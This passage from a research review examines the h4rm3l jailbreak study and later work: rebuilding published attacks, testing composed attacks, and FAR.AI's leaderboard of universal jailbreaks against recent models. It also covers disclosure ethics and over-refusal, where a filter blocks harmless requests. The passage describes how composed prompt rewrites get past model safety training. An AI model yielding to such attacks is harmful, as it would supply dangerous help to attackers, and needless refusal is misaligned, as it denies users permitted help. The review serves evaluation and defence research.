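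Another appendix describes cases that the researchers found hard to judge. They called an answer unclear when a model only repeated the request. They called it harmful when a model gave a list of false headlines instead of the complete fake story requested, or agreed to write malicious software but produced no code. A high success rate therefore shows that a model went along with many requests, but some of its answers may have been useless to a criminal.

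### Small samples and lucky attacks

The scores from the search are much less certain than those from the benchmark. An attack that works on 60 percent of all requests has a 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, chance of succeeding on five random requests in a row. Among 1,000 such attacks, about 78 would get a perfect score, and a researcher who picks the top scorers would choose those 78 over equally good attacks that were less lucky. Their scores would tend to fall if retested.

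During the search, the top 20 attacks on Llama 3 8B reached an average success rate above 80 percent. The average fell to 54 percent for the ten attacks selected for the benchmark, which were tested on 50 requests. On Haiku, one of the ten selected attacks succeeded on only one of 50 requests.

Retesting also changes the comparison of search methods on GPT-4o. Doumbouya and colleagues ran the top ten attacks from each of the four GPT-4o searches on 50 requests. This adds 30 attacks to the 83 transformations, for a total of 113 programs in the Stanford database. Attacks found with the score rule had an average success rate of 80 percent, compared with 71 percent for the offspring rule and 70 percent for uniform choice, so the offspring rule's lead over uniform choice nearly disappeared. Attacks from the search with only the two generic primitives averaged 26 percent, which strengthens the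 case for specialized primitives.

The researchers observed that small changes to an attack's program sometimes came with large changes in its success rate, and they took this as a sign of how sensitive the models are to wording. Some of this apparent sensitivity is probably noise, because two attacks that both work on 60 percent of requests will score at least 40 points apart about a third of the time when each is tested on five random requests.

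Fifty requests give a better but still imprecise estimate. For 47 successes out of 50, or 94 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 84 to 98 percent. For Sonnet's 44 percent, it runs from about 31 to 58 percent. These intervals account for chance in which requests the researchers drew, but not for the classifier's mistakes or the slight upward bias from reporting the best of 60 attacks.

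Other test conditions can matter even more. One published attack on GPT-3.5 succeeded on 2 percent of requests in the main benchmark and on 58 percent in the defense tests when no defense was in use. The choice of requests alone is very unlikely to explain a gap that wide. A change in the model, the attack's settings or the scoring could have caused it, so small differences between figures from separate experiments deserve little weight.

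### The two figures for Claude 3 Sonnet

While the experiments were running, Anthropic noticed the repeated harmful content and added safety filters to the researchers' account. The researchers ran the benchmark afterwards, so its figures for Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet describe the models with these extra filters. Doumbouya and colleagues say these results are not comparable with those for the other four models. The low success rate of attacks on Sonnet therefore does not show that it was the safest of the six in ordinary use.

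In the introduction to the ICLR version, Doumbouya and colleagues nevertheless state that several attacks had success rates above 90 percent on Sonnet. In August 2024, they had put this at over 80 percent. Neither figure can come from the tests on 50 requests, where no attack on Sonnet did better than 46 percent. Both must refer to scores from the search, where some attacks succeeded on all five requests they were tried on. Those scores move in steps of 20 percent, so "over 80" and "over 90" both mean five successes out of five, and the higher claim required no new evidence.

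A score of five out of five is weak evidence for a success rate above 90 percent. On its own, it is consistent with a true rate of about 50 percent, and these attacks were the top scorers among the 1,766 that the search tried on Sonnet. The ten chosen for the benchmark averaged 28 percent in it. Part of that drop must come from choosing attacks that had scored well by luck, since the Llama 3 8B attacks also fell sharply, and part probably comes from Anthropic's filters. Because of those filters, the benchmark's 44 percent may understate how vulnerable Sonnet was to an ordinary user in early 2024.

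## Later tests of the paper's claims and the question of release, 2025 to 2026

Doumbouya and colleagues argue that a safety test has to keep changing. New attacks appear all the time, so a fixed list soon misses some. A small change to an attack can also turn a failure into a success, although the five-request scores from the search exaggerated this effect. Attacks that work on one model often fail on another, so a list that works well against one model can make another look safe. The researchers add that jailbreaks can happen by accident, for instance when a misspelled question gets past a model's safety training and exposes a child to disturbing content.

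Scores from a changing test are hard to compare. Suppose a tester runs a new search on each generation of a model, and the best attack's success rate falls from 80 to 60 percent. The newer model may be safer, but the second search may also have had fewer rounds, a weaker helper model or a stricter judge. HarmBench and JailbreakBench reduced this problem by fixing the requests and the scoring. If the attacks are fixed too, a developer can train a model against them, and the model's score then improves more than its safety does.

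### Rebuilding published attacks in one test

In *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), Fang, Zheng and colleagues try to keep a jailbreak test up to date and its results comparable by using AI agents to turn jailbreak papers into working code for one common test. One language model reads the paper and writes a plan, another writes the code, and a third checks the code line by line against the plan. The system then runs the attack under the paper's original conditions and compares its success rate with the one the paper reported. If the rebuilt attack falls more than ten points short, another agent gets one attempt to find and fix the mistake. Rebuilding an attack takes 28 minutes on average.

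Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks this way, 22 of them with the help of public code. The average success rate was only 0.26 points above the published one, but individual results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high, with a typical error of 5.7 points. The repair step targeted only shortfalls, which raised the average by nearly two points.

The researchers then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with requests from AdvBench and GPT-4o as the only judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 79 percent of the time on average, and at least 50 percent of the time under every attack. GPT-5.1 averaged 30 percent, but individual attacks ranged from 0 to 94 percent. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had the lowest average, 9 percent. Half of the attacks never worked on it, but one succeeded on 82 percent of requests, so a tester without that attack could easily have called the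 model safe. These results, which come from different attacks, a different judge and newer models, support Doumbouya and colleagues' point that models have specific weaknesses.

Jailbreak Foundry makes scores comparable within one edition of the test, but each new attack changes a model's average. A fair comparison with an older model therefore requires running the new attack on that model too, which is impossible once a company has withdrawn it. Fang and colleagues leave versioned releases, with checks that old results still hold, to future work. Unlike h4rm3l, their system rebuilds published attacks and does not search for new ones.

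### Does combining attacks help?

h4rm3l rests on the idea that combined attacks can beat single ones. Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, tested this with 12 simple methods of rewriting a prompt. They applied every method after every other, which makes 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs, and ran each pair on the 520 AdvBench requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model. Most methods were weak when used alone, with average success rates of 7 to 15 percent depending on the model.

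A pair had to meet two conditions to count as a success. Both changes had to be recognizable in the final prompt, and the pair had to beat each of its parts:

ASR(A then B) > max(ASR(A), ASR(B))

Only 5 to 14 percent of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) met both conditions, and no pair did better than its parts on all three models. Many failed because one change erased the other, which can happen because a language model carries out every rewriting step in this study. For example, if one step spells the words of a harmless question backwards and the next asks a model to rephrase it, the model may restore the normal spelling. In other pairs, adding the strongest method to a weak one often worked better than the weak method alone but worse than the strongest method alone.

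Bugnot and colleagues' counting method also kept the figure low. For each model, they removed the pairs in which both changes survived less often than in the median pair. That left about half of the 132 pairs able to succeed, and about 10 to 28 percent of these did. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because they scored each pair only on the requests where both changes survived but scored single methods on all 520.

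These findings are compatible with h4rm3l's, where success generally rose with the number of primitives. Bugnot and colleagues tried every pair and did not adjust any of them to the target, while h4rm3l's longer programs came from a search that kept the better ones as examples. Such a search can work well even if most combinations fail. If one new combination in ten improves on its parts, a round of 20 proposals will contain two improvements on average, and the search can build on those. Many h4rm3l primitives are also ordinary code, which applies a change exactly as written and is less likely than a language model to erase an earlier one.

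The two studies are therefore consistent, since combinations picked blindly seldom help, but a search can find the ones that do. Bugnot and colleagues tested chains of at most two steps and suggest longer chains and searches guided by a language model as future work, although h4rm3l had already tried both in 2024.

### Random and expert combinations on 2026 models

FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, ran a much larger test of combined attacks in the summer of 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 primitives, mostly from public sources, that can form over 100 million combinations. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The test used 72 requests in each of five areas of serious harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

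The researchers call a combination "universal" if it gets at least one model to comply with at least 75 percent of the requests in at least one area, even if it fails on all other models and in all other areas. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per area. If it succeeded at least half the time, they tried it on 24 more, and they used the full set only for combinations that passed both rounds.

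| Model | Universal among 1,000 random | Universal among 500 expert-guided | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

An expert-guided combination was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok 4.5 and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the expert had not tailored the combinations to either model. This fits h4rm3l's result that searches did better with specialized, human-designed primitives.

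The random combinations also allow a better test of what each step contributes than h4rm3l's comparison of long and short programs. Because the primitives were combined at random, Timm and colleagues could compare the success rates of combinations with and without a given primitive. The five primitives that the expert favored most, relative to chance, all raised the success rate. Five that the expert left out made almost no difference or lowered it. Adding steps can therefore help or hurt, depending on which steps are added. The researchers allowed at most one encoding or similar transformation per combination, because models often could not read a prompt that had gone through several.

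The test probably undercounts universal jailbreaks. On 600 answers that people had labeled, the automatic judge counted 2 percent of the failed attacks as successes but missed 24 percent of the successful ones. At those rates, a combination that worked on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent, below the cutoff. The judge's errors were similar for Grok and Gemini, so they are unlikely to explain the gap between those models and the two that resisted the attacks.

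Zero successes in 1,000 random tries is good evidence that such jailbreaks are rare, but the true share could still be around 0.3 percent. More importantly for h4rm3l, Timm and colleagues excluded all "dynamic" methods, which repeatedly query the target and change the attack in response. They say these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. h4rm3l's search is dynamic because it uses the target's answers to choose which programs serve as examples. The results therefore do not show how well Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would resist it.

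Timm and colleagues left out dynamic methods because a separate search for each attack and each request would take too many resources. This objection applies less to h4rm3l, which searches for programs that work on many requests. Eighty rounds of its search take at most 8,000 queries to the target model, whereas the first stage of FAR.AI's test took 60,000 queries per model.

Other testers have found ways past models that resist simple attacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk, Davies explains that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found jailbreaks in every frontier system it had tested. The effort required varied a great deal. Within six months, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Davies attributes such gains to engineering work on safeguards, since more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

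### Newer models and h4rm3l's influence

FAR.AI announced its results on July 29 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and plans to update the leaderboard as new models come out. The July edition of the full report appears to be the latest, and it does not cover the models released in the fall. No one appears to have published a rerun of h4rm3l's search, or of its 83 transformations, on current models.

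The nearest substitute is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its November 2026 figures give a single jailbreak attempt a 5.7 percent chance of getting help with chemical weapons from Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4 percent chance from GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once 44 percent of the time on Gemini 4 Neon and 13 percent on GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them.

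FAR.AI's primitives and combinations resemble h4rm3l's, but that alone is not evidence of influence. Timm and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, and Bugnot and colleagues do not cite h4rm3l. *PurpCode* (2025), a paper on safer code generation, cites it under both an earlier title, which describes it as "a dynamic benchmark", and the final title, which describes it as "a language".

h4rm3l's results also live on in the Stanford measurement database. Anyone using them should know that the database drops answers that the classifier marked as unclear, while Doumbouya and colleagues counted them as failed attacks. If an attack on 50 requests got 20 harmful answers, 20 refusals and 10 unclear answers, its success rate would be 40 percent by the paper's method but 50 percent in the database.

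### Publishing attacks and the tools that make them

Doumbouya and colleagues released h4rm3l's language, search program and classifier as open-source software. In their ethics statement, they describe the purpose as "solely" defensive, acknowledge that people could misuse the toolkit, and ask them not to. They present publication as a way to inform developers about the weaknesses, and promise to maintain the project and update its guidelines. The Stanford database, however, lists the dataset as gated, meaning that users need permission from the original host, and for this reason omits the text of the requests.

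Restricting the dataset while releasing the toolkit offers limited protection, because anyone with the toolkit and access to a model can search for new attacks. The toolkit is probably more dangerous than the old attacks. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreak prompts to stop working as companies patch them, but they expect the underlying techniques to still work in new forms. For the same reason, the toolkit is more useful to defenders than a list of attacks on models from early 2024.

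Some other researchers have been more cautious. Bugnot and colleagues reported their findings to developers before publication and withheld details that would help someone carry out the attacks. FAR.AI sent companies a full report before publishing a redacted version, and it offers the full report on request to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. Fang and colleagues did publish their code, but acknowledged that it could make known attacks easier to run at scale.

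Fang and colleagues also had their system reproduce five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code as well. The average success rate was 66.5 percent without the code and 86.3 percent with it. The difference ranged from 5 to 49 points across the five attacks, which were not a random sample. Withholding code thus makes an attack weaker or harder to reproduce, but a capable AI system can often recover most of an attack's effectiveness from a published description.

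Private reporting has its own problems, described in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* by Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, and at least one co-author. Developers listen to reports but dispute how serious they are, set their own timetables for repairs, and do not guarantee action. Researchers may also be afraid to report anything, because looking for harmful answers breaks the companies' usage rules. Anthropic's filters on the h4rm3l group's account show how a company can mistake research for abuse, or at least treat the two alike. These complaints support better reporting channels and legal protection for researchers, but do not by themselves justify releasing a working attack tool to everyone.

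The main argument for releasing h4rm3l is that it gives outside testers a common language and a working search program, which they could not easily build themselves. The argument would be stronger if developers had used the toolkit to fix a documented weakness, but the paper reports no such fix. Evidence of harm is also missing, so whether release is justified depends largely on how much one expects defenders and attackers to gain from it.

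The ethics statement warns that a filter trained on h4rm3l's attacks might refuse harmless requests, because it could learn to associate a technique with harm. For instance, if every training example in Morse code is an attack, the filter may block someone who asks for help with a Morse code riddle. Doumbouya and colleagues recommend monitoring for such effects, but their benchmark cannot detect them because it contains only harmful requests.

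h4rm3l also makes a partial remedy easy. A developer can apply the same transformations to harmless requests and teach the filter to let those through. Testers can also measure both kinds of error. The company behind Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December 2026 that rates models on refusing harmful requests, including under common attacks, and on answering harmless ones. A model that refused everything would look perfect in h4rm3l's benchmark but not on such an index.

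### Doumbouya's later work on interpretable networks

Doumbouya has since turned to the design of the networks themselves. Doumbouya's *Research Statement* (October 2025) centers on "Tversky neural networks", named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who in 1977 proposed that people judge similarity by comparing features. In Tversky's model, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

*S*(*a*, *b*) = θ*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α*f*(*A* − *B*) − β*f*(*B* − *A*)

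where *A* and *B* are the two sets of features, *f* measures how much a set of features matters, and θ, α and β are weights. Shared features raise the similarity, and features that only one of the two has lower it. Suppose a sketch of a face has 3 features, all of which the real face shares, and the face has 7 more. If *f* simply counts features and the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the similarity of the sketch to the face is 3 − 0.7 = 2.3, but that of the face to the sketch is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5. Ordinary networks usually compare things with geometric measures that give the same answer in both directions.

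Tversky's original model works with sets, which the usual method of training networks cannot handle. Doumbouya developed a version that works with this method, and reports that a modified GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, predicted text better with 35 percent fewer parameters. Operations on the features of its words could also separate meanings, such as "plant" the factory from "plant" the living thing. If a network's features are this easy to read, developers might be able to find the ones behind a harmful behavior and change them.

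Doumbouya presents this as a possible route to safer models, based on "preliminary experiments" with the modified GPT-2, but gives no safety measurements. In the same passage, Doumbouya writes that h4rm3l achieved 90 percent success rates against GPT-4o and Claude 3. The benchmark results support that figure for GPT-4o but not for either Claude 3 model.

Separating two meanings of a word also falls far short of preventing jailbreaks. The original GPT-2 had no safety training, so it had no learned refusals for an attack to overcome. To test the idea, researchers would need to build a Tversky network that can hold a conversation, train it to refuse harmful requests, and run a search such as h4rm3l's on both it and an ordinary network with the same training.
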